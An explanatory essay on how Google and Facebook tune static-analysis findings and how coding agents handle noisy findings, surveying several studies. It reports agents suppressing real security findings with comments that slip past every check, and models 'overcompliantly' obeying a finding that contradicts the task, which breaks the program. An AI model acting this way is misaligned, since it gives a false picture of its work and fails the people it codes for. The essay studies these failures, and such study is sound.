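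The subtraction slightly underestimates the false positive rate, because the 30% should apply only to the real findings. If developers fix 70% of the real findings and none of the false ones, a fix rate of 50% implies that 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or 71%, are real and 29% are false. But they suspected that developers leave real races unfixed more often than unused values, which would lower the estimate. Their samples of ignored findings also suggested a false positive rate of about 20%. They were reluctant to give an exact rate, because sometimes neither the programmer nor the reviewer could tell after hours of work whether a race was real.

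The rule for unused values also shows the danger of judging rules by fix rate alone. If Google applied its 10% limit to every finding developers left unfixed, not just to those they marked "Not useful", it would have to switch off a rule whose findings are always correct.

### Zoncolan's three routes

Zoncolan's developers began with a list of serious past incidents from Facebook's security engineers and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. The programming language or a secure framework now prevented most of the flaws. In the rest, untrusted data passed through several functions into a sensitive operation, so the developers built a taint analysis. It covers the whole codebase in less than 30 minutes on one 24-core server.

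Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) describes one such flaw, which an outside researcher reported. A page for adding members to a group built a form's address by joining fixed text to a username from the visitor's request. If an attacker supplied `../../users/delete_user/` as the username, the form would go to a different page, and submitting it would delete the user's account. Zoncolan finds the flaw by following the username from the request to the form's address.

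The reader of a finding depends on how reliable its category is.

| Findings | Reader | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws in very reliable categories | The author and reviewers of the change | Zoncolan comments directly on the change, explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw and refers to past incidents |
| New flaws in categories that need an expert's judgement | The security engineer on call, who takes a turn at handling urgent problems | The engineer checks the finding, blocks the change if necessary and helps the author rewrite it |
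| All findings in the codebase, including those too doubtful for the other two routes | Security specialists reviewing a project or a type of flaw | They filter the list, for example by the source of the data or the length of its path, and file a task for the product team if a flaw is real |

New rules start on the third route. A security engineer who discovers a new type of vulnerability works with Zoncolan's developers on a rule, and specialists review its results on the existing code. If a finding is false, they explain why to the developers, who refine the analysis. Once the rule has been tested enough, the two teams decide whether to run it on changes as well. They often filter its output first, for instance by dropping findings that involve very long data paths or pages outsiders can't reach. By 2019, about a third of the categories ran on changes.

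The system for routing findings mattered as much here as accuracy. A finding too doubtful to show the author can go to the on-call engineer, and one too doubtful for the on-call engineer still appears in the full list after the change merges. The flaw may be live before a specialist looks at it, but switching off the rule would lose the finding altogether.

### What Zoncolan caught and missed

In 2018, Zoncolan helped find more than 1,100 security issues serious enough to need immediate action. According to Facebook, 46% went to the developers who wrote the code without involving a security engineer, and on-call security engineers handled 33% before the code merged. The other 21% went to other security engineers, typically after the code had merged, when someone ran a new rule over the whole codebase.

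Facebook rates vulnerabilities from 1 to 5 and counts those rated 3 or higher as severe. Distefano and colleagues report that, in one six-month period, Zoncolan stopped 211 severe issues at diff time and specialists found 122 in the full list. The full list produced more fixes overall, as expected, because it covers every category. But the third of categories that ran on changes accounted for 63% of the severe issues, so the teams had apparently promoted the most important rules to diff time.

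Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or the company's bug bounty program. Other methods found more than half, so a company with an equally good analyzer would still need its reviewers and outside researchers.

Facebook also knew of about 11 flaws that Zoncolan had missed. That count includes only flaws that belonged to a category Zoncolan had rules for and that somebody later noticed. The low count is evidence that the existing rules worked well on the flaws they were meant to catch, but it is weak evidence of high recall across all security flaws.

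People acted on close to 80% of Zoncolan's findings. This figure counts different kinds of action, such as an author editing a code change until the finding disappeared, or a specialist working through the full list and filing a task for another team. It still suggests that Zoncolan produced less noise than Facebook said it would tolerate.

A better example of that tolerance is Pysa, which Facebook built with Zoncolan's methods to analyze Instagram's Python code. Its main users are security engineers. Facebook's *Pysa* (2020) breaks down the 330 issues Pysa reported in proposed changes in the first half of 2020. Forty-nine were significant, 131 were real but less severe because of mitigating circumstances, and 150, or 45%, were false. The engineers read about three false findings for each significant flaw, and Facebook considered this a good tradeoff. But it warned that too many false positives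 could tire its engineers and hide real issues. It kept refining the rules, and for some types of vulnerability, every finding was eventually valid.

### Where Google and Facebook differ

Facebook and Google largely agree on how to treat ordinary developers. Both report findings during review, hide most old problems, and test a rule on existing code before developers see it. They also pay more attention to how people respond than to whether each finding is technically true. Zoncolan comments directly on a change only if the category of finding is very reliable, a policy Google would probably accept.

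Google requires an analyzer that exceeds the limit to improve or be switched off, whereas Facebook looks for people who will tolerate more false positives. Google also dropped severity ratings, but Facebook keeps them to help its specialists decide which flaws to write rules for and which findings to spend time on.

The companies also chose different kinds of analysis. Google kept its widely used analyzers simple. Facebook reviewed its bug fixes in 2017 and found that over half of the fixes for null errors, data races and security issues involved bugs that spanned several functions. An analyzer that examined one function at a time would have missed these bugs. Facebook had more to lose from missing them, because it couldn't repair its phone apps at will and its privacy checks protected all its users. It could also afford a permanent team of analysis experts.

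Facebook's policy is therefore harder to copy than Google's. A company without security engineers to read the doubtful findings can only send comments directly to developers, and those comments need to be nearly as precise as Google's.

### Meta's recent work and the specialist's time

Meta still develops Infer. *Compositional Static Callgraph Reachability Analysis for WhatsApp Android App Health* (Hajdu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents an analysis that finds slow operations reachable from functions that need to be fast. The analysis itself still has to be quick enough to give feedback on code changes. *An LLVM frontend for Infer for Swift analysis* (2026) extends Infer to Swift, which Meta's iPhone apps increasingly use. But the fix rates for Infer and Zoncolan date from 2019 or earlier, before agents wrote much of the company's code.

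In a newer experiment, Meta accepted far more noise than it did from either analyzer. For *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tests for changes that a risk model had flagged as likely to cause serious failures. They looked for tests that passed on the old code and failed on the new. After filtering out likely mistakes, they messaged 41 engineers to ask whether the change in behaviour was intended. Only 8 of the 41 reports (19.5%) revealed real bugs, but 4 of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers said that dismissing a false report took a few minutes.

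If each of the 33 false reports took five minutes to check, together they took less than three hours, which is very little time for finding four serious failures. But the reports came from tests rather than static analysis, and each engineer received one polite question from a colleague. An engineer who received forty such questions might have ignored them, as engineers ignored Infer's nightly list.

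Meta now allocates reviewers' attention by risk too. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer. One model estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident in production. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For changes by Meta's coding agent, the limit is the safest 20%, or 50% for types of task with a strong safety record. A language model then reads the change, and any sign of a security flaw such as SQL injection rules out automatic approval. RADAR had merged over 331,000 changes by the time of the study. They caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, but since RADAR selects changes for their low risk, this doesn't show that its reviews are better than a person's.

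Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Security engineers face the same pressure. In 2018 the on-call engineers handled a third of Zoncolan's 1,100 serious issues, or about one a day, in addition to the false and minor findings they discarded. With 51% more changes and the same share of flaws, they would have had about 550 serious issues a year instead of 360. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers who tried another Meta agent, which repairs failing tests, said it was often difficult to find an expert to review its changes.

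A company can reduce this load by making a category of findings reliable enough to send straight to code authors, or by making the flaw impossible. Meta (2026) describes the second approach for Android, where its security team wraps risky system functions in safe versions and uses generative AI to move existing code to them. Both approaches require specialists to spend time at the start designing the safe versions, writing the rules and reviewing each new rule's noisy first results.

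## Whether agents can be given noisier findings than people

Facebook could keep noisy rules running because its security specialists expected to discard many of the findings. A coding agent might review those findings for a few cents. It does not get bored after a run of false findings, it can work through a list of any length, and it can open other files to check whether a finding is right. Developers can check findings too, but Coverity's customers often didn't bother. If agents are as different as this suggests, a company could give them findings from rules that are too noisy for developers, and catch flaws it now misses.

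The claim that agents can be given noisier findings than people is mostly an inference from what agents can do, and no company or researcher seems to have defended it in full. The closest to a defense is *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on the website of the software writer Martin Fowler. Its author had agents rebuild an internal dashboard and gave them findings from several analyzers. Teams used to neglect such tools partly because somebody had to keep the list of findings clean, and the author thinks agents may now make that feasible. The author rewrote the message for a rule against untyped values so that the agent would decide whether a type was worth adding and, if not, suppress the finding and give a reason. The agent could also raise the limits in rules about length and complexity slightly, so that the rules would fire again if the code got worse. The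 author found these exceptions a good place to start a code review.

The author also found that the agent often raised the complexity limit when it could have improved the code, apparently because that rule's message didn't tell it to make exceptions rarely. Every new set of rules produced both irrelevant and important findings, and the author worried that too many would push the agent into needless rewriting. This is one developer's experience with one application, so it illustrates the argument but provides little evidence that it is right.

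### Sorting findings before repairing them

Better evidence comes from CodeCureAgent (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), a system that handles findings from SonarQube, a widely used commercial analyzer, one at a time.

1. One agent decides whether the finding is real. It can read the rule's documentation, open files and search for other uses of the code. Before giving a verdict it has to answer whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything.
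2. A second agent repairs the code if the finding is real. If it is false, the agent adds a comment that suppresses it.
3. An ordinary program builds the project, reruns SonarQube to confirm that the finding has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the project's tests. If any of these fails, the error message goes back to the second agent, which tries again.

The first step exists because some repairs do damage. In one project, SonarQube reported a private field that seemed unused in its class, and the rule's documented fix was to delete it. But one of the project's libraries generated code that needed the field, so an agent that repaired every finding would have broken the program.

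Joos and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 findings from 106 Java projects, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The final change passed all three checks in 968 cases. One of the researchers examined 291 of the results by hand, one for each rule, and judged 251 (86.3%) correct from start to finish. The verdicts on those 291 findings were as follows.

| | Agent called it real | Agent called it false | Total |
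|---|---|---|---|
| Real finding | 186 | 19 | 205 |
| False finding | 5 | 81 | 86 |
| Total | 191 | 100 | 291 |

About 30% of the findings were false, the level at which Coverity's customers started to ignore the tool. The agent recognised 81 of the 86 false findings and tried to repair only five. But it also suppressed 19 of the 205 real findings, or about 9%.

The checks in the third step are good at catching bad repairs. Without them, 249 of the 1,000 changes would have been faulty, and the error messages helped the agent fix most of those. The checks are almost useless against mistaken suppressions, because a suppression comment makes the finding disappear without affecting the build or the tests. Of the 304 findings that the agent called false, 303 passed the checks.

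Each finding took an average of 4.4 minutes and cost 2.9 cents, so an agent could dismiss 300 false findings for less than ten dollars, which is less than any company would have to pay developers to do it. However, nearly 88% of the findings were about maintainability and only 31 of the 1,000 were about security. Suppressing a real finding about an awkward method name does little harm, and the experiment provides little evidence about suppressing more serious ones.

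### Real flaws among the dismissed findings

The share of real security flaws that agents dismiss varies widely with the type of flaw. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four analyzers on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java web programs, about half of which contain a deliberate vulnerability. Together, the analyzers flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs. They then asked agents to decide which findings were real. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running in a framework called SWE-agent, removed the most false findings, leaving 6.3% of the safe programs flagged.

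The same agent dismissed 314 of the 1,411 real vulnerabilities it assessed, or 22%. If the analyzers had flagged all 1,411, the agent would have raised the share of real findings from about half to 93%, but discarded those 314 real flaws. Google and Coverity made a similar trade when they withheld doubtful findings.

| Type of flaw | Real vulnerabilities the agent dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (untrusted text that runs as code in a visitor's browser) | 0.4% |
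| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the secure setting | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

An agent can settle the first three by following the data through the program. Whether an encryption method is too weak depends on outside knowledge and on what an attacker might do, and the agent often dismissed such findings as advice on good practice. A company could therefore let this agent discard SQL injection findings at little risk, but letting it discard findings about hashing would nearly switch the rule off. Xiong and Zhang recommend against automatic suppression in general.

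They also tested the agent on 50 CodeQL findings in recent C and C++ code. It recognised 21 of the 22 false findings and dismissed only one of the 28 real ones. When the researchers gave the same model all the files the agent had opened in a single prompt, it recognised just 8 of the 22. The agent's advantage came from deciding what to look at next, so experiments that don't let the model do this may underrate what agents can do with noisy findings.

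Newer models still dismiss real bugs. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 200 findings from Android kernel drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it missed 11 to 18 of the 40, depending on the method. Li and colleagues point out that dismissing a finding is logically harder than confirming one, because a single execution that triggers the error proves a bug, while a correct dismissal has to rule out every such execution.

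One of their examples is a driver that fills a list of 16 entries. The driver checks that a 64-bit number from the user is no greater than 16, then copies it into a 32-bit variable. If the user supplies −(2³² − 17), the number passes the check because it is negative, but the copy turns it into 17 and the driver writes past the end of the list. An earlier language-model filter and a human reviewer had both missed this bug.

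Li and colleagues therefore had the model prepare the evidence and left the decision to Frama-C/Eva, a precise analyzer that is too slow to run on a whole kernel. The model writes a small program that sets up the conditions around the suspect code, and the analyzer examines that program for all possible inputs. Further checks look for signs that the model has left out inputs or paths that matter. The system drops a finding only if those checks pass and the analyzer rules out the error. With each of four models, it removed between 78 and 102 of the 160 false findings and none of the 40 bugs. Forty bugs is a small sample, and a method that wrongly drops 7% of bugs would still keep all 40 about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues' system also leaves at least a third of the false findings for somebody to read.

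*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study inside a company, found that LLMs reviewed findings far faster than people did, at an acceptable price. But their recall stayed below the 90% the company expected, so people still had to review some of the findings.

### The objection that agents act on false findings

The opposite view is that agents need more precise findings than people do. Manish Kapur, a marketing executive at Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, argues in *How SonarQube minimizes false positives in code analysis below 5%* that an agent told to fix a nonexistent problem may introduce a real bug or get stuck in a loop of pointless changes. Sonar has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an analyzer that it advertises as precise. Kapur reports that 3.2% of the 137 million issues on which users gave feedback in 2025 were false positives.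 The 30% in the CodeCureAgent sample isn't directly comparable, because Joos and colleagues gave rare rules as much weight as common ones and counted deliberate violations as false positives.

The argument itself doesn't depend on Sonar's figures. For a human reader, a finding was worth reporting when p × L > c, where p is the probability that it is real, L the cost of missing the flaw and c the cost of checking. People mostly leave their code alone when they disbelieve a finding, so a false one costs them only the time to read it. An agent may change the code, which adds a term:

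p × L > c + (1 − p) × b × D.

Here b is the probability that the agent breaks working code in response to a false finding, and D is the cost of the damage. Suppose a break costs $200 to find and repair. CodeCureAgent tried to repair 5 of 86 false findings, so b was at most about 6%, and each false finding would cost up to $12 in expected damage. That is about 400 times what the agent costs to run. The true figure is lower because not every needless repair breaks something, and the tests catch some that do. Still, the case for giving agents noisier findings depends much more on b than on the low cost of having an agent read them.

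### An experiment with findings that contradict the task

The study by Lunghi and colleagues, in which Semgrep checked each line as a model wrote it, gives some idea of how large b can be. The researchers used two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger and newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. All three are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each wrote Python programs for three sets of tasks.

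| Benchmark | Tasks | Test of security | How the analyzers' findings fit the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | The analyzers rarely report anything |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running server | The most frequent finding contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model acting as judge | The analyzers flag most solutions, by design |

Lunghi and colleagues tested two ways of giving the model a finding during generation, either as a comment in the code or as an addition to the prompt, which they call Steering. They compared these with two existing methods that revise a finished program over several rounds, using reports or scores from Bandit. As baselines, they also had models write programs with no help and revise their own work without an analyzer.

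None of the security tests relied on Semgrep or Bandit, so a model couldn't score well just by making their findings disappear. The accuracy of the RiskyPy judge is the least certain of the three. It agreed with each of two human experts on just under three quarters of 50 programs, but the experts agreed with each other on only two thirds.

The findings on RiskyPy were nearly as noisy as those that agents are supposed to tolerate. Of the working programs that the analyzers flagged, the judge considered 39% to 52% secure. Even so, Steering raised DeepSeek's share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, though the model reached 63.5% by criticising its own code without any findings. Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method. On BaxBench, where the findings conflicted with the task, Steering reduced DeepSeek's share from 38.9% to 28.6%.

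### Overcompliance

The BaxBench tasks require a web server that listens on the address 0.0.0.0, so it accepts connections from other machines. The tests can't reach it otherwise. One of Semgrep's rules flags this setting because careless use may expose a private service to the network. Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. In 83 cases the rule interrupted a model whose unguided program had worked. The model removed the required setting anyway in 79 of them, and two of the three models never kept it.

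Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance, where the model obeys a finding that contradicts the task's requirements and so breaks the program. Typically the model made the server accept connections only from its own machine. With DeepSeek, the share of applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that attackers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but many of the attacks failed only because they could no longer reach the server. An agent that ran its own tests might not notice the fault, because a test on the same machine can still connect. The fault would appear once somebody deployed the server.

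The models did not act on every finding. Another rule flags programs that fetch a web address chosen at run time, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept this behaviour in 53.4% of 73 cases. This may be because it is easier to see that a program has to fetch the address its user supplies than that a server has to listen on a particular address, but the experiment didn't test this.

Models are much harder to mislead when they only have to judge the code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions along with analyzer notes, some of which they had falsified. A false report of a missing check did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. One DeepSeek model recognised 67% of the repaired functions as safe when the notes were true, and 79% when they falsely reported a missing check. The false report made the model look for the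 check, which it usually found. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the model that Lunghi and colleagues also used, disputed 75% of the false reports.

The two results are compatible because the findings were wrong in different ways. Liu and Gao's false reports misdescribed the code, and a model could refute them by reading it. Semgrep correctly reported that the server listened on every address. That finding was wrong only because the task required the setting, so the model had to weigh the finding against its instructions. A model that is good at spotting factual errors may still follow bad advice based on a true statement about the code.

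Liu and Gao also found that false reassurance did more damage than false alarms. When notes claimed that a missing check was present, the first DeepSeek model detected 64% of real vulnerabilities, down from 75%. Telling the models to treat such notes as unverified claims at first seemed to raise accuracy by 18 points, but the gain shrank to 8 points on new functions and was no longer significant. Having the model check each note in a separate call before the audit worked better, with a gain of 12 points on new functions. For a second model, the gain was half as large and might have been chance.

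Lunghi and colleagues' models also disregarded an instruction to put the task first. Both experiments support a design like CodeCureAgent's, where the agent must judge a finding before editing anything. But a separate step can make a model too sceptical. When Liu and Gao asked the first DeepSeek model to check individual notes, it rejected 45% of the true concerns as well as 79% of the false ones.

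### Which findings a model can repair

Lunghi and colleagues also broke down Steering's results by rule. They compared each program in which a rule had interrupted the model with the program the model had written without help. A case counted as solved if the original worked but was insecure and the new version worked and was secure. It counted as broken if the new version no longer worked. The table gives the share solved minus the share broken, in percentage points, with the number of cases in brackets.

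| What the rule flags | Severity label | Usual repair | DeepSeek | Qwen 72B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe XML parser | Error | Swap in a safe parser | +28.3 (99) | +3.0 (99) | −6.1 (33) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | Warning | Rewrite the code that handles the text | +63.6 (33) | −33.3 (63) | −31.6 (19) |
| `pickle`, which can run code hidden in a data file | Warning | Change how the program stores data | +41.7 (12) | −21.4 (14) | −50.0 (6) |
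| Command passed to the system shell | Error | Turn the command into a list of arguments | −2.2 (45) | −4.2 (48) | −27.8 (18) |
| Server that accepts outside connections | Warning | None, because the task requires it | −23.1 (78) | −15.9 (82) | −25.9 (27) |

Replacing the XML parser is a small, mechanical change because the safe version offers the same functions, so the rest of the program can stay as it is. This was the only repair that helped more than one model.

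Removing `eval` is much harder. A calculator program might use it to turn the text "2 + 3 * 4" into 14 with one line of code. Without it, the program needs code to read the numbers, apply the operators in the right order and reject anything else. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none. The Qwen models often removed `eval` and then failed to build a working replacement. The larger Qwen, with five times as many parameters, did no better than the smaller one. DeepSeek differs from both in developer, age and size, so the experiment can't show which of these made it more capable.

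No model solved a single case of the required server setting, which isn't surprising, as there was nothing to repair.

The severity labels don't predict these results. The XML and shell rules are both labeled errors, but the XML rule had the best record across the three models and the shell rule was negative for all of them. The `eval` rule is only a warning, yet it produced DeepSeek's largest gain. Severity describes how much harm a flaw could do, which gives Facebook a good reason to have a specialist look at a doubtful finding. It doesn't indicate whether a model can make the repair, and a severe finding with a difficult repair may be the worst kind to give a weak model.

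The figures in the table probably understate the damage. Lunghi and colleagues classed a case as "did nothing", not as broken, whenever the original program was already secure, even if the new version no longer worked. On BaxBench, DeepSeek had about 45 fewer working applications with Steering than without it, but only 18 of the cases involving the server rule count as broken. Most of the others were presumably secure programs that stopped working, which is the damage one would expect from false findings.

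The samples are also small. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted a model under Steering, and only six did so ten or more times for any model. Many of the cases come from repeated runs of the same task, so they are not independent. Each model wrote a single file and couldn't explore a repository or run tests, abilities that made a big difference in Xiong and Zhang's experiment. A full coding agent with a stronger model might refuse more of the bad advice. The results show that overcompliance happens and that an instruction doesn't reliably prevent it, but not how often it happens in a company that uses the best current agents.

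### Why Google's measure stops working

Google finds bad rules by watching for findings that developers don't act on. An agent that acts on nearly everything removes that signal.

The models left the setting alone in 4 of the 83 cases, so the server rule's effective false positive rate was 4.8% by Google's definition. The rule would pass Google's 10% limit, even though every one of its findings contradicted the task. The rule about web addresses would fail, because DeepSeek ignored it more than half the time. When agents are the audience, a rule whose bad advice they follow, causing damage, can therefore score better than one whose bad advice they resist.

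Google's "Not useful" button has the same weakness unless the agent has an equivalent and uses it. Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring the model either to fix a finding or to justify the flagged behaviour by pointing to the specification. A company could then count how often agents reject each rule's findings. In the hand-checked CodeCureAgent sample, about 30% of the findings were false and the agent rejected 34%, so its rejection rate was a fair estimate of the overall noise.

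But the results behind that average differ widely between rules. Xiong and Zhang's agent dismissed 85% of the real weak-hashing flaws, and a company that trusted those rejections would switch off a rule that had found real flaws. Somebody has to check a sample of the agent's decisions for each rule, both repairs and rejections, because an overcompliant agent's mistakes will be among the repairs.

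## The case that static findings alone cannot decide a merge

A company can check how agents respond to each rule's findings and still merge insecure code, because many flaws produce no finding. A gate that relies on an analyzer lets through any change without findings, so even with carefully chosen rules it can stop only the flaws those rules describe.

Many serious flaws come from leaving out something the program needs, and what it needs depends on what it is for. The repaired `find_orders`, for example, still shows any visitor any customer's orders, but the same code would be correct in a tool for the company's support staff. The rule about who may call the function may be in another file, in a design document or not written down at all. Faulty logic and bad configuration raise the same problem. Code that applies a discount twice looks like any other code, and a folder that anyone can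 read is fine for a shop's product photos but not for its invoices.

Agents often leave flaws of this kind. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six agents rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Each vulnerability yielded three tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of the project. Hidden tests then ran the program to check whether it worked and whether it withstood an attack. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1%.

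The rate varied heavily by type of flaw. Across all six agents, it was 34.3% for memory errors, where the defense is usually a check right beside the code it protects, and 18.3% for access control. It was only 0.7% for the exposure of private information and 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address it should refuse. The last two figures come from only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but both types also stayed near the bottom in a further test, where adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the overall rate of three agents by 16 to 22 points. The agents could not tell which data was private or which addresses were off limits, and an analyzer that reads the same code can't determine this either.

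### How much the analyzers saw

Lunghi and colleagues measured this blind spot before they gave any findings to a model. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs that models had written without help, and compared the findings with the results of each benchmark's security test, called its security oracle, counting only programs that worked. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The base rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, which is also the precision expected from flagging programs at random.

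| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 347 | 166 | 211 |
| Insecure | 215 | 68 | 96 |
| Flagged | 12 | 57 | 189 |
| Flagged and insecure | 9 | 22 | 90 |
| Insecure but not flagged | 206 | 46 | 6 |
| Secure but flagged | 3 | 35 | 99 |
| Base rate | 62.0% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Precision | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Recall | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |

A gate that blocked every flagged program in SecEvalPlus would let 335 programs through, and 206 of them (61%) would be insecure. Without the gate, 62% would be insecure. Only 12 programs were flagged. Nine of those were insecure, a precision of 75%, but flagging 12 programs at random would have caught about seven or eight insecure ones.

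On BaxBench, the gate would slightly increase the share of applications open to attack, from 41% before gating to 42% of the 109 it would let through. The analyzers flagged 36% of the secure applications but only 32% of the insecure ones. Their most frequent finding concerns the server address that every task requires, so it does not help predict whether an attack will succeed.

Recall was higher on RiskyPy, at 94%, but the analyzers flagged nine in ten of all the programs, so they could hardly miss many insecure ones. The gate would reduce the share of insecure programs from 46% to 27%, but it would also block 99 of the 115 secure programs. Recall was also high because RiskyPy kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to it. The benchmark therefore can't show how much analyzers detect in ordinary code.

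These figures understate what static analysis can do, for two reasons. Lunghi and colleagues used a general set of Semgrep rules without adapting it to the tasks, and neither Semgrep with those rules nor Bandit traces data as thoroughly as CodeQL. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, CodeQL's precision was well above the base rate, so its findings were informative, but it missed two thirds of the insecure programs. Low recall isn't confined to security. Free tools together detected only 8 of the 31 defects that Wynter planted in pull requests.

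### What studies of agents' code can show

Low recall also affects what researchers know about agents, because the easiest way to count flaws in thousands of real changes is to run an analyzer on them. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, along with a record of who wrote each line. They ran Semgrep on the code before and after each commit. Commits in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, which they call vibe coding, introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 added lines. That is about 3.8 times the rate for commits written entirely by people, which was 0.12.

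The ratio covers only flaws that Semgrep has rules for, and some of the findings are presumably false positives. The rate over all commits was 0.13, so close to the human rate of 0.12 that vibe coding can have supplied only a few percent of the added lines, although it accounted for 41% of the sessions. The human-only commits must therefore have been very large. If they included generated or copied files, the rate for code that people typed would be higher than 0.12, and the gap with vibe coding would be smaller.

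*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) compares five coding agents by running SonarQube before and after 1,210 of their merged bug fixes. The average change from Cursor introduced 8.3 issues and the average change from Codex 0.5. Per line changed, the differences between agents largely vanished, although Cursor still looked somewhat worse. An agent that writes larger changes will produce more findings even if its code is no worse, so a company that compares agents by findings per pull request may pick one just because it was given smaller jobs.

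SonarQube reported no vulnerabilities in those 1,210 changes, but it did report 83 "security hotspots", places where security deserves a closer look. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) drew on the same collection of agents' pull requests but used a language model and manual analysis. It found at least one security smell, a sign of a possible weakness, in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests. Most of the smells concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside packages and tools that a project depends on. The two results are compatible, since a smell is much weaker evidence than a vulnerability and *Trust but Verify?* concentrated on sensitive files. But a company with only SonarQube's vulnerability count would have concluded that the agents' fixes had no security problems.

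Sakib and colleagues also found that people, not agents, introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and keys that leaked in these pull requests. Existing automated and human checks missed 81.1% of the leaks. Many passwords and keys have a recognisable form, so better static rules might catch more of them.

Benchmarks can avoid depending on analyzers by attacking the finished program. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the same requirements people had been working on when they introduced memory errors into 41 C and C++ projects, along with the code as it stood just before. The best combination, the SWE-agent framework with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 49 of the 105 tasks correctly, but only 25 (23.8% of all tasks) both correctly and securely.

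Chen and colleagues mainly tested solutions with an exploit for the original flaw, but they also used Semgrep to look for new flaws, so their measure still depends partly on static analysis. They checked 120 of the flagged programs by hand and found that about half were harmless. These false positives change the overall result little, because on average only 4.9% of solutions failed on a Semgrep finding alone. Wu and colleagues relied entirely on attacks and got a similar best score with newer models and seven languages.

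Human review is the other safeguard a company might use instead of findings. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 pull requests in which agents did security work, about 4% of those examined. Reviewers took longer over them than over other agent changes and merged them less often. Rejection had more to do with how complex and wordy a pull request was than with its security content. The study measures what reviewers decided, so it can't show how many flaws they caught or missed.

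### Running the program and judging what happens

Instead of reading the code, a check can run it, attack it and look at the result. When Wu and colleagues prepared their benchmark, they found that many of the security tests they had inherited searched the code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. Five security experts rewrote the tests so that each one carried out an attack.

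A company can't have five experts write attacks for every pull request. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that automates this work and runs before a change is accepted.

1. FALCON lists the functions, methods and classes that the change touches, leaving out test files.
2. A language model, the attacker, writes five to ten probes for each. A probe is a script that calls the changed code with hostile input or in a hostile setting. It might plant a file with a unique marker outside the folder that the program is supposed to read. The probe doesn't state what the correct result would be.
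3. FALCON discards any probe that replaces the code under attack or performs the dangerous operation itself, because either could make secure code look insecure.
4. The other probes run in an isolated environment, and FALCON records the input, output, errors, side effects and function calls. If the record doesn't show that the code under attack caused the suspicious event, FALCON ignores the probe.
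5. A verifier examines each record. It looks first for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 fixed detectors, such as one that fires if the program outputs the planted marker. A language model judges only the records that remain unclear, and it never sees the source code.
6. If any record shows a violation, the agent receives the probe, the record and the reason, and tries to repair the code. There are at most five rounds. If no probe produced usable evidence, the verdict is "no evidence" rather than "secure".

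For the original `find_orders`, a probe could supply `x' OR '1'='1` as the customer. The SQL detector fires if this text reaches the database as part of the command, but not if the code passes the name as a parameter. The missing authorization check is harder to test for, because FALCON's detector for it fires only if the program gives protected data to someone the task describes as unauthorised. If the task never says who may see the orders, running the program doesn't settle the matter either.

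Le and colleagues separate attacking from judging because it is easier to decide whether one recorded run broke a rule than whether any possible run could. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it judged recorded runs and 61% of the time when it judged source code. The complete verifier was right in over 98% of cases and cost about a fourteenth as much as having GPT-5.2 judge the source.

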